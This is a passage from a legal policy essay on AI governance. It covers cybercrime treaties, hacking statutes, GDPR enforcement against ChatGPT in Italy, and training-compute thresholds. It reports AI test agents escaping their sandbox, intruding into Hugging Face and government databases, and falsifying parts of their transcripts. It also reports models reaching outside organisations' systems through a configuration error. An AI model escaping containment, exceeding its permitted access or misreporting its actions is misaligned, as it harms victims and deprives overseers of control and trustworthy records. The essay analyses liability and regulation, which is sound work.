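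This could matter a good deal in OpenAI's case. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. A manager who saw the signs and carried on might have accepted the risk, which some countries treat as acting intentionally, whereas one who missed them was at most careless.

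For most cybercrime, these national differences hardly matter. A thief who logs into a bank with a stolen password acts intentionally under any definition. The flexible wording therefore made the convention easier to join without hindering co-operation much. But an intrusion that no human ordered could, under the same wording, be a crime in one member country and not in another.

Both companies in the Hugging Face case are American, so it did not test co-operation between states. Other cases may, because Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If a prosecutor in one of those countries requested OpenAI's records from the United States, the request would have to describe the crime under investigation. If American law did not recognise it as a crime, the United States could refuse the request on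 the ground of dual criminality.

### Holding the company liable

A company has no mind of its own, so Article 12 of the convention makes it liable for certain acts by people. It is liable if someone in a leading position, such as a director, commits one of the treaty's offences for the company's benefit. It is also liable if someone more junior does so because a leading person failed to supervise them.

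The rule on supervision looks as if it should fit. Under the Council of Europe's commentary, failing to supervise includes failing to take reasonable measures against crime, judged by factors such as the type and size of the business and established good practice. The commentary even refers to a company's "employees or agents". OpenAI has admitted that it learned of an attack lasting several days only after the victim announced it.

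But Article 12, as reprinted by the Council of Europe, requires an offence by "a natural person acting under its authority", meaning a human being. However badly OpenAI supervised its software, this rule applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime with the necessary intention.

Another obstacle is that the article requires the offence itself to be for the company's benefit. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities accurately, and agents that cheat ruin the measurement. A prosecutor might reply that the company gained from testing quickly with little supervision, but that benefit would come from carelessness rather than from the offence.

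Article 12 lets each country choose whether a company's liability is criminal, civil or administrative, so a country could comply by punishing companies with regulatory fines. But whichever kind it chooses, the treaty requires liability only where a person has committed an offence.

Supporters of the convention can fairly call this gap narrow. A criminal who tells an AI agent to rob a bank commits the same offences as one who types the commands himself. The convention's investigative powers also remain useful. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know who was behind the intrusion, so the police could treat it as an ordinary crime and seek to preserve the evidence. And the convention sets only a minimum, so any party may add an offence of recklessly letting a dangerous system loose.

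These are good reasons to keep using the convention against criminals who use AI, but they do not make it a good model for governing the companies that build the most capable agents, because the worst accidents may involve no criminal. If one country created a new offence, the others would not have to adopt it. Investigators would also have to treat the agents' records with some suspicion, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

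### British doubts and an American theory

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic hacking offence requires a person to make a computer perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. HSF Kramer writes that nobody has tested how the intent and knowledge requirements apply to the operator of an autonomous agent.

Another section of the Act looks more promising for prosecutors. It covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, including acts that a person causes to be done, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. But the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. HSF Kramer doubts that the section applies when the operator did not know that the agent would act against someone else's computer.

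*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reaches a similar conclusion. The firm sees no apparent intent to secure unauthorised access, and thinks a case based on negligence or recklessness may not fit easily within the statute. It identifies a possible gap in the law and asks whether carelessly releasing a system capable of real cyber harm should be an offence.

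Cohen and colleagues are more willing to imagine a prosecution in the United States. They point to a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. OpenAI took a model good at exploiting software flaws, removed its safeguards and gave it a restricted connection to the outside. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk by doing so.

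They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction. Morris had released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further instructions from him. The case supports the idea that someone can be guilty of a computer intrusion without directing each step, and an AI agent could be seen as a more sophisticated program of the same kind.

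The analogy is weaker than it first appears. Morris may not have wanted the damage, but he wrote his program to enter other people's computers and deliberately put it on the network. OpenAI's staff built a sandbox, however flawed, to keep their agents away from other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues' other precedent, a 2021 ruling on a software update that Porsche sent to its customers' cars, has the same weakness, since Porsche meant the update to reach the cars.

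The recklessness provision has this problem too. It requires only recklessness for the damage, but the access that leads to the damage must be intentional. Even the damage might be disputed. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, the agent used a setting that only simulates the result. But Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials.

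The doubters seem to have the better case under the current wording of the British and American statutes. Mishcon de Reya is right that the next company will find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen such an attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Such a record would help prove recklessness but would not show that anyone meant the agents to break into Hugging Face.

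The gap is even wider for more ordinary mistakes. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked its test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no connection. A theory based on deliberately removing safeguards would be harder to apply to an accidental connection, although the harm to the victims could be the same.

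In June, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to give priority to cases in which someone uses AI to access computers illegally. The executive order may make prosecutors more willing to try the American theory, but it cannot change the elements of the offence. As of early August, no court had ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

### Duties that need no guilty mind

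The rules on reporting data breaches do not depend on the attacker's state of mind. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, of which Britain keeps its own version, a breach includes the "accidental or unlawful" loss or disclosure of personal data through a security failure, whether the cause is a thief, an employee's mistake or an AI agent.

If the agents had copied the names and email addresses of Hugging Face's French users, the company would normally have had to notify a European regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. HSF Kramer notes that the company could do so before finishing its investigation and supply the details in stages. For important services, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also requires an early warning within 24 hours and a final report within a month, whether or not the incident involves personal data. Convention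 108+ would also require notification of serious breaches.

Breach-notification duties are easy to apply and have spread widely, but they fall on the victim. Hugging Face would have to answer to the regulator for its own security. The duties would not by themselves require OpenAI to disclose anything about how it ran its tests.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty does not depend on intent. According to HSF Kramer, whether the Hugging Face intrusion was serious enough to report depends on its consequences. It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to prototypes that a developer never sells, such as one of the models involved. The Commission gained the power to enforce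 these rules on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack ended.

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under this law to report the attack. A reporting law can avoid the problem of proving intent, but legislators still have to decide which accidents it covers.

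American officials turned to older and more general laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They demanded that it preserve its records of the intrusion and of earlier incidents, and asked it to stop hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it could control them.

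California went further and filed its suit on 16 November. The complaint's first page cites section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, including unlawful or deceptive business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities stop a public nuisance. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

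This theory avoids the main difficulty of a hacking charge, which is proving that somebody wanted the models to enter Hugging Face's computers. Bonta alleges only that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. The remedies are also aimed at future behaviour. Boone (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones.

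The allegations are unproven. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. It is fair to object to blaming OpenAI alone when other companies have the same problem, but this also supports rules that cover all of them.

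Such rules would be harder to spread through a treaty like the Budapest Convention. The convention's investigative powers are for criminal investigations and proceedings, so a foreign regulator looking into an accident, or a government bringing a nuisance suit, could not use them in the same way. Nuisance and unfair competition also mean different things in different legal systems. California can bring this case largely because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Even so, Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

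A treaty could instead require developers to contain their agents and report escapes, regardless of anyone's intent. It would be closer to industrial-accident law than to a list of crimes. Countries would have to agree on what counts as adequate containment and who may inspect it, questions the Budapest Convention did not have to settle.

### AI-made sexual images

The older model works much better for some other AI harms. Article 9 of the Budapest Convention requires parties to outlaw producing child sexual abuse material for distribution by computer, as well as offering, distributing, procuring or possessing it. The definition includes "realistic images" of a minor. The Council of Europe explained in 2001 that this phrase covers altered photographs of real people and pictures "generated entirely by the computer", more than twenty years before image generators became widely available.

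The drafters considered the objection that such a picture may involve no real child. They replied that people might use these images to encourage or seduce children into taking part in abuse, and that the images form part of a subculture that favours such abuse. This reasoning applies however the picture is made, whether with a modern AI model or the software of 2001.

Suppose a man in one member country uses an AI model to make realistic abuse images and sells them online to a buyer in another. The model generated the images, but the man decided what to make and whom to sell it to. Payment records and server logs may identify him. Prosecutors in the two countries can describe the offence in much the same terms and ask each other for evidence, as they would if he had used a camera. Countries can harmonise their laws on this act because they can define it without mentioning how the AI works,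 and because a person intended it.

The agreement is only partial. National standards decide what counts as pornographic, and parties may reserve the right not to criminalise possession, or realistic images that involve no real child. But a government must declare any such reservation when it signs or joins, so the other parties know where its law differs. The differences over "intentionally" are harder to see because they are scattered through each country's court decisions.

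Article 9 also has limits when applied to "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. A fake image of a child may fall under the article if it amounts to what the commentary calls lascivious exhibition, but the article does not protect adults. In the UN cybercrime convention, Article 14 covers sexual abuse material involving children, and Article 16 would make it an offence to distribute an intimate image of an adult without consent. However, Article 16's definition refers to a visual recording that was private when made, which fits a leaked photograph better than a fake nude made by an app.

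People who supply the apps present a different problem, because aiding a crime under the Budapest Convention requires an intention that the crime be committed, and a developer can claim to have sold a harmless novelty. Article 6 prohibits trading in criminal tools only if they are for hacking, interception or sabotage. The drafters also limited the offence to programs designed or adapted primarily for crime, because they did not want to outlaw products with legitimate uses.

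The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, to the AI Act through an amendment in force since July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's prohibitions apply to putting an AI system on the market as well as to using it, so regulators can fine a supplier without first finding a customer who has made an illegal picture.

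Banning an app sold for undressing people in photographs is easier than regulating a general-purpose model, because the app has an obvious use. The EU's ban also applies to foreign companies that offer such apps there. But if the developer lives outside the EU, European regulators may struggle to collect a fine, and neither cybercrime treaty obliges the developer's home country to criminalise the sale itself.

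## Data-protection law and ChatGPT in Italy

Hacking law is hard to apply to AI developers because it requires someone to have intended the intrusion. Data-protection law is easier to apply, since under the GDPR a regulator can fine a company that was merely negligent. Italy's data-protection authority used the GDPR against ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the chatbot's launch and before the EU had an AI law. Italy is a party to Convention 108, which contains the same basic principles, but the authority took its powers from the GDPR. The regulation allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

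### Four weeks in 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Up to 440 of them were in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the final decision in the case by Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante). The Garante began an inquiry that soon went well beyond the bug. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order restricting OpenAI's use of the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT there.

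The Garante had four concerns. OpenAI had not told people that it was using their data, and seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on them. ChatGPT gave false information about people. And although the service was meant for people over 13, OpenAI did not check users' ages.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users and give both a way to object to it. It had to correct false personal data, or erase them if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and had to choose between their consent and its "legitimate interest", a basis that does not require permission. It also had to ask users' ages, plan a stronger age check, and run a publicity campaign on Italian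 radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, although it was still researching how to correct errors. The Garante let ChatGPT return (IAPP, *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*).

The Italian case is probably the best evidence for governing AI with data-protection law. One national regulator, the Garante, got a leading AI company to change its product in about four weeks, using a 2016 law and no AI treaty. Some of the changes applied outside Italy, because OpenAI offered its new objection and erasure form to users across Europe. OpenAI later confirmed to the Garante that, before the intervention, people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out of having their data used for training.

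The Garante's influence depended on OpenAI wanting to keep its Italian customers, about 1.8 million of whom used ChatGPT each month. The Garante had less success with the publicity campaign. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers without agreeing the content with the regulator. The Garante objected strongly, but by then ChatGPT was already back online.

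### A fine that did not last

The Garante formally charged OpenAI in January 2024 and decided the case on 2 November. It announced a €15 million fine on 20 December, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported, and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT, properly informed people, checked ages, or run the earlier campaign as ordered. OpenAI had also reported the March 2023 breach to the Irish regulator instead of the Italian one.

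OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

The court's reasoning depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop". A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead regulator, in the country where it has its main establishment, but a company with no EU establishment can face the regulator of every member state. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. Its Irish subsidiary was recognised as one on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought its charges.

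The Garante tried to divide the case, keeping the violations it considered complete before that date and sending Ireland those it considered still under way. The court found no legal basis for this division. It followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. The court did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds, which included objections to each finding.

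The findings may well have been sound. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) questions the size of the fine but considers the underlying violations hard to contest. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary from June 2026, criticises the judgment for removing the Italian regulator from the case without showing that the Irish one could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had any base in Ireland. About a dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no EU establishment, and the commentary warns that all those cases could collapse if DeepSeek opened an office in one country shortly before the others issued fines.

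The judgment usefully sets a clear cut-off date, and it follows the Board's opinion closely. But the commentary is right that a regulator needs power over the conduct as well as the company, and the court did not explain where Ireland would get the power over the conduct. The EU's Court of Justice has not settled the point. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed to Italy's Court of Cassation.

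Convention 108 has no one-stop shop, so this dispute could not arise under the treaty. Each party would apply its own law, and OpenAI would have to answer to dozens of regulators. A country with only a few thousand ChatGPT users would be unlikely to get the response that Italy got. The judgment still leaves room for another quick intervention because, as the court noted, the GDPR lets any national regulator take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection.

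### Purpose

Suppose a physiotherapist in Bologna has a web page with her name, phone number and clinic address. A developer copies the page, along with billions of others, to train a language model. Under both Convention 108 and the GDPR, the developer must have a specified purpose for using her details and may use them only in ways compatible with that purpose.

The purpose-limitation rule can force a company to be open about what it is doing. In March 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy said it used personal information to "improve" its services and "conduct research". The Garante objected that nearly every online company says it wants to improve its services, and that few readers would understand this to mean training a new kind of AI. The rule also helps when a company collects data for one activity and reuses it for another. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is investigating whether X lawfully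 used people's posts to train its Grok models, and the inquiry covers purpose limitation, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

But the rule restricts a developer much less once the developer openly states that its purpose is to train a general-purpose model. A judge can easily tell that selling insurance has nothing to do with why a hotel keeps guest records. The physiotherapist's page, by contrast, helps train a model that may translate a letter, write software or discuss back pain, and none of these uses is obviously incompatible with the purpose of building a model that can do many things.

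A regulator could demand a narrower purpose from the maker of an appointment-booking tool, but that demand would defeat the point of building a general-purpose model. The Board's main guidance on AI models, Opinion 28/2024 from December 2024, explicitly leaves aside whether one purpose is compatible with another.

### Legal basis

Convention 108 requires only that processing be fair and lawful, but Convention 108+ calls for consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law. The GDPR lists six bases. Most of these do not suit training on web pages. The physiotherapist has no contract with the developer, and the developer could not realistically ask everyone named on the internet for consent. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99 per cent of the data in its models' first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It said it could not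 exclude personal information in advance because the models needed that information to learn how language works.

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interest. Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator requested, accepts that a developer may be able to rely on it and sets out a three-step test. The developer must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way to do so. Finally, the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

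The Board counts people's reasonable expectations as part of the third step. The physiotherapist presumably expects patients to find her page, and perhaps search engines to list it, but it is much less clear whether she should expect an AI developer to copy it. A developer can improve its position by filtering out personal details, avoiding sensitive sites and letting people opt out before training starts. OpenAI argued that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices about its work, but the Garante replied that ordinary people had no reason to read them.

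Regulators find it easier to check whether a company has done this assessment than whether its conclusion is right. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI completed the first draft of its assessment on 24 February 2023. The Garante could therefore find a violation from the dates alone. It did not decide whether legitimate interest was a good enough basis for training, and passed that question to Ireland's data-protection regulator.

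The Irish regulator has since required Meta and LinkedIn to improve transparency, use less personal data and protect under-18s when they train models on their users' data. But McCann FitzGerald notes that the regulator has not approved either company's processing. Three years after the Italian order, companies had better paperwork and more safeguards, but regulators had still not settled whether the training itself was lawful.

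Under Opinion 28/2024, a regulator that finds training unlawful may order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not enough, the whole model. Erasing the model would be a far harsher penalty than the Italian fine for a company whose main product is one very expensive model, and a regulator may hesitate to order it over data that make up a tiny part of the training material.

Whether the GDPR applies to training depends partly on where the company offers its product. OpenAI argued that the law did not apply to its earlier training in the United States, and began to apply only after people in the EU discovered ChatGPT. The Garante rejected the second argument because OpenAI itself had made the service available to people in the EU. But it dated the violation from the launch, not from the training. The GDPR might not apply to a developer that trained a model in California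 on Europeans' web pages and never offered it in Europe.

### Accuracy

The duty to keep personal data accurate is easy to apply to a hotel, where someone can check a guest's recorded date of birth against a passport. A language model instead builds an answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, and OpenAI told the Garante that its model contained strings of numbers, not a database.

The model could therefore generate a false statement that the physiotherapist had lost her licence, even if every page about her in the training data was correct. A prospective patient might see this statement in one conversation and not in the next. It could harm the physiotherapist, but the developer would have no wrong entry to look up.

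OpenAI pointed to its warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and to a November 2023 study in which its models made fewer false statements than competing ones. It also said that no language model could be completely accurate. A task force of the European Data Protection Board had examined the problem in May 2024. According to the Garante's summary of the task force's report, OpenAI processed the data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information, but users are likely to believe the answers anyway. Warnings help users judge the answers but do not release the company from the duty of accuracy.

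The law requires reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data. This puts useful pressure on a developer to reduce errors, but the law sets no error rate at which the developer has done enough, whether one false statement about a person in a thousand answers or one in a million. The Garante called the legal problem far from solved. It regarded the possible violation as still continuing, so it sent this question to Ireland as well.

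### Correction and erasure

OpenAI told the Garante that it corrects errors by further training the model where possible, and otherwise filters the output so that ChatGPT does not give the person's information. If the physiotherapist complains and OpenAI uses the filter, ChatGPT will stop making the false statement, but patients will also be unable to get her correct address from it. When someone asks for erasure, OpenAI blocks the information in ChatGPT's answers and removes it from the data for future models. It does not claim to remove what the existing model has already learned.

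In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train its models. Unhappy with the answer, they complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had no index linking its training data to particular people. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, and did not find the complainant's, but it could not find every passage that mentioned them.

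OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had earlier said they were still dissatisfied, but did not answer the regulator's last message, and the regulator treated the case as settled in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. The complainant also received an explanation and a copy of the other data OpenAI held, but neither they nor OpenAI could say what the training data contained about the complainant. Under Convention 108, a person's ability to see their own file is one of the main checks on compliance.

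How far these rights extend to the model itself depends on whether it contains personal data. OpenAI argued that information loses its material form when the company breaks text into small units for training. Opinion 28/2024 does not accept this as a general rule. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The developer must document this, and regulators must judge it case by case. A model that can output the physiotherapist's telephone number would probably not count as anonymous.

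### Harm without personal data

Data regulators have continued to act on AI since the Italian case. In May 2026 Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI's original training of ChatGPT had broken their privacy laws, and OpenAI agreed to use much less personal information for new models (MLex, *OpenAI reaches deal with Canadian regulators to limit private data*, 2026). Canada is not a party to Convention 108, so similar principles can have similar effects outside the treaty. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, partly over weak protection of minors (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *AI*). In February the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the use of Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

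Convention 108's committee has also been adapting the treaty's principles to AI, with guidelines in 2019 and current work on language models. Supporters of the data-protection model can reasonably argue that all this gives regulators influence over much more than data handling. A commercial chatbot can hardly operate without processing its users' data, so a regulator that can stop the processing can stop the product. The Garante used this power to make OpenAI ask users' ages, which has as much to do with child protection as with privacy.

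However, regulators can use this power only to enforce data rules. Suppose a company trains a model on chemistry handbooks, patents and computer-generated text, after removing every name. A customer asks how to make a nerve agent in a garage, and the model gives instructions that work. Neither Convention 108 nor the GDPR applies to the instructions, because they are not about an identifiable person. The company does hold the customer's name and questions, but it may have a valid legal basis for keeping them, store them securely and delete them on request. It would then have complied with every data rule even though its model helped someone make a chemical weapon.

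The same limit applies to AI agents. An agent at a waterworks could open the wrong valve and flood a street without touching anyone's personal data. If the agents at Hugging Face had taken only test answers, data-protection law would not have applied, although the break-in would have been just as serious. The Irish regulator was able to review OpenAI's data-protection assessment for ChatGPT Agent before its EU launch because the product handles its users' personal data. The regulator would have no such basis for reviewing an agent that a developer keeps in its own laboratory and that works only on software and test problems.

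## Training-compute thresholds in law

Data-protection law applies to an AI model only through the personal data involved. A law about the most powerful models has to specify which models it covers, and the EU and California both do this by setting a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. These thresholds are much more precise than anything in the Council of Europe's AI Convention, but they become outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. The Budapest Convention has avoided this problem with a definition that has needed no amendment in 25 years.

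### How "computer system" lasted

Article 1 of the cybercrime treaty defines a computer system as any device, or group of connected devices, that processes data automatically by running a program. The definition describes what a device does and leaves out speed, size and components, so it covers an office desktop from 2001 as well as the servers that run a chatbot.

Smartphones and other handheld devices raised the first doubts about what counted as a computer system. The Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the treaty's parties, discussed them at its first meeting, in March 2006, and agreed that they were computer systems because they produce, process and transmit data. In December 2012 it turned this understanding into a guidance note, reprinted in its *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019), without any state having to ratify a change. The note also mentions personal digital assistants,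 pocket organisers that few people still use.

In June 2013 the committee did the same for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, going through the treaty article by article. Setting up a botnet requires illegal access to other people's machines and alters their data, and using one to flood a website hinders the working of a system. The treaty already covered each of these acts.

Guidance notes work less well where the treaty's drafters had not agreed on the substance. Article 32 lets police obtain data stored in another member country, without asking that country, if the data are public or if someone entitled to disclose them consents. The drafters discussed other situations at length but decided it was too early for binding rules. Thirteen years later, the Cybercrime Convention Committee could only repeat that the treaty neither authorises nor precludes access in those situations.

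The definition of a computer system could also be broad because it mainly identifies what criminals may not attack. It protects the owner of an internet-connected thermostat without imposing any duties on them. A definition of a frontier AI model, however, burdens every company that falls within it, since those companies must pay for tests, reports and security. Legislators therefore want to leave most companies out, so they need a boundary.

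### Two laws and their numbers

Compute makes a convenient boundary because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas the developer can measure a model's abilities only after at least some of the training, when someone might already have stolen the model. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion fragments needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the EU's threshold and below California's. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because large amounts of compute are expensive.

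Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this test, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

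The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more rigid. A model counts as a frontier model only if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law as enacted gives officials no power to designate a smaller model as a frontier model. From 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A frontier model's developer must publish a report on the model when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with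 annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the threshold starting in 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but gives no agency the power to change it.

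Such laws can spread without a treaty. New York and Illinois have also legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance around the world. Much of the Budapest Convention's influence has likewise come from legislators copying its text. But each legislature that adopts a compute threshold has to keep revising it, while a country that copied the convention's definition of a computer system in 2005 could leave it unchanged.

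### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures that cast doubt on California's threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably fewer, and that some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figures include the later stages of training, so a narrower way of counting does not explain why the models fell below the threshold. Any of them that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside California's definition.

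According to the Chinese technology news report IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss strong models. He also expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes that it trains more efficiently. If he is right, a compute threshold can have the perverse effect of covering a mediocre model that was trained inefficiently while missing a better one that needed less compute.

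McCandlish added that relying on the 10²⁶ line had left the Hugging Face intrusion unregulated, but this is probably not the whole explanation. He acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, and the agents belonged to OpenAI. KQED had traced the gap to SB 53's narrow definition of an incident and its exclusion of safety evaluations, and lowering the threshold would change neither. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, calls it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

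Anthropic changed its mind about thresholds. In December 2025 it praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly dropping their safety practices, and said its own federal proposal avoided locking in technical approaches. By June 2026 it was recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's. Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers of models above that threshold only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

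David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is far too low. He puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, and warns that the threshold could raise costs for smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In October he had predicted that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal would address much of this complaint, if the bill keeps them.

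Sacks and Anthropic may both be right about the figures. A reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic spoke only of "most" of its models, so its largest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can hardly check this, because laboratories normally keep their training compute secret.

Sacks and Anthropic also want the threshold to do different things, and a fixed number will eventually fail at both. Sacks wants it to pick out the few companies at the frontier, so it has to rise as those companies buy more chips. Anthropic is worried about models that can do serious harm, and a threshold meant to catch them has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

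### What a sixfold gain does to a threshold

The best-known recent estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one scale of capability, and then related a model's place on the scale to its training compute:

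C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability and F is the number of operations in its training. The factor k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama series, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b had been rising by 0.297 a year. The compute required for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

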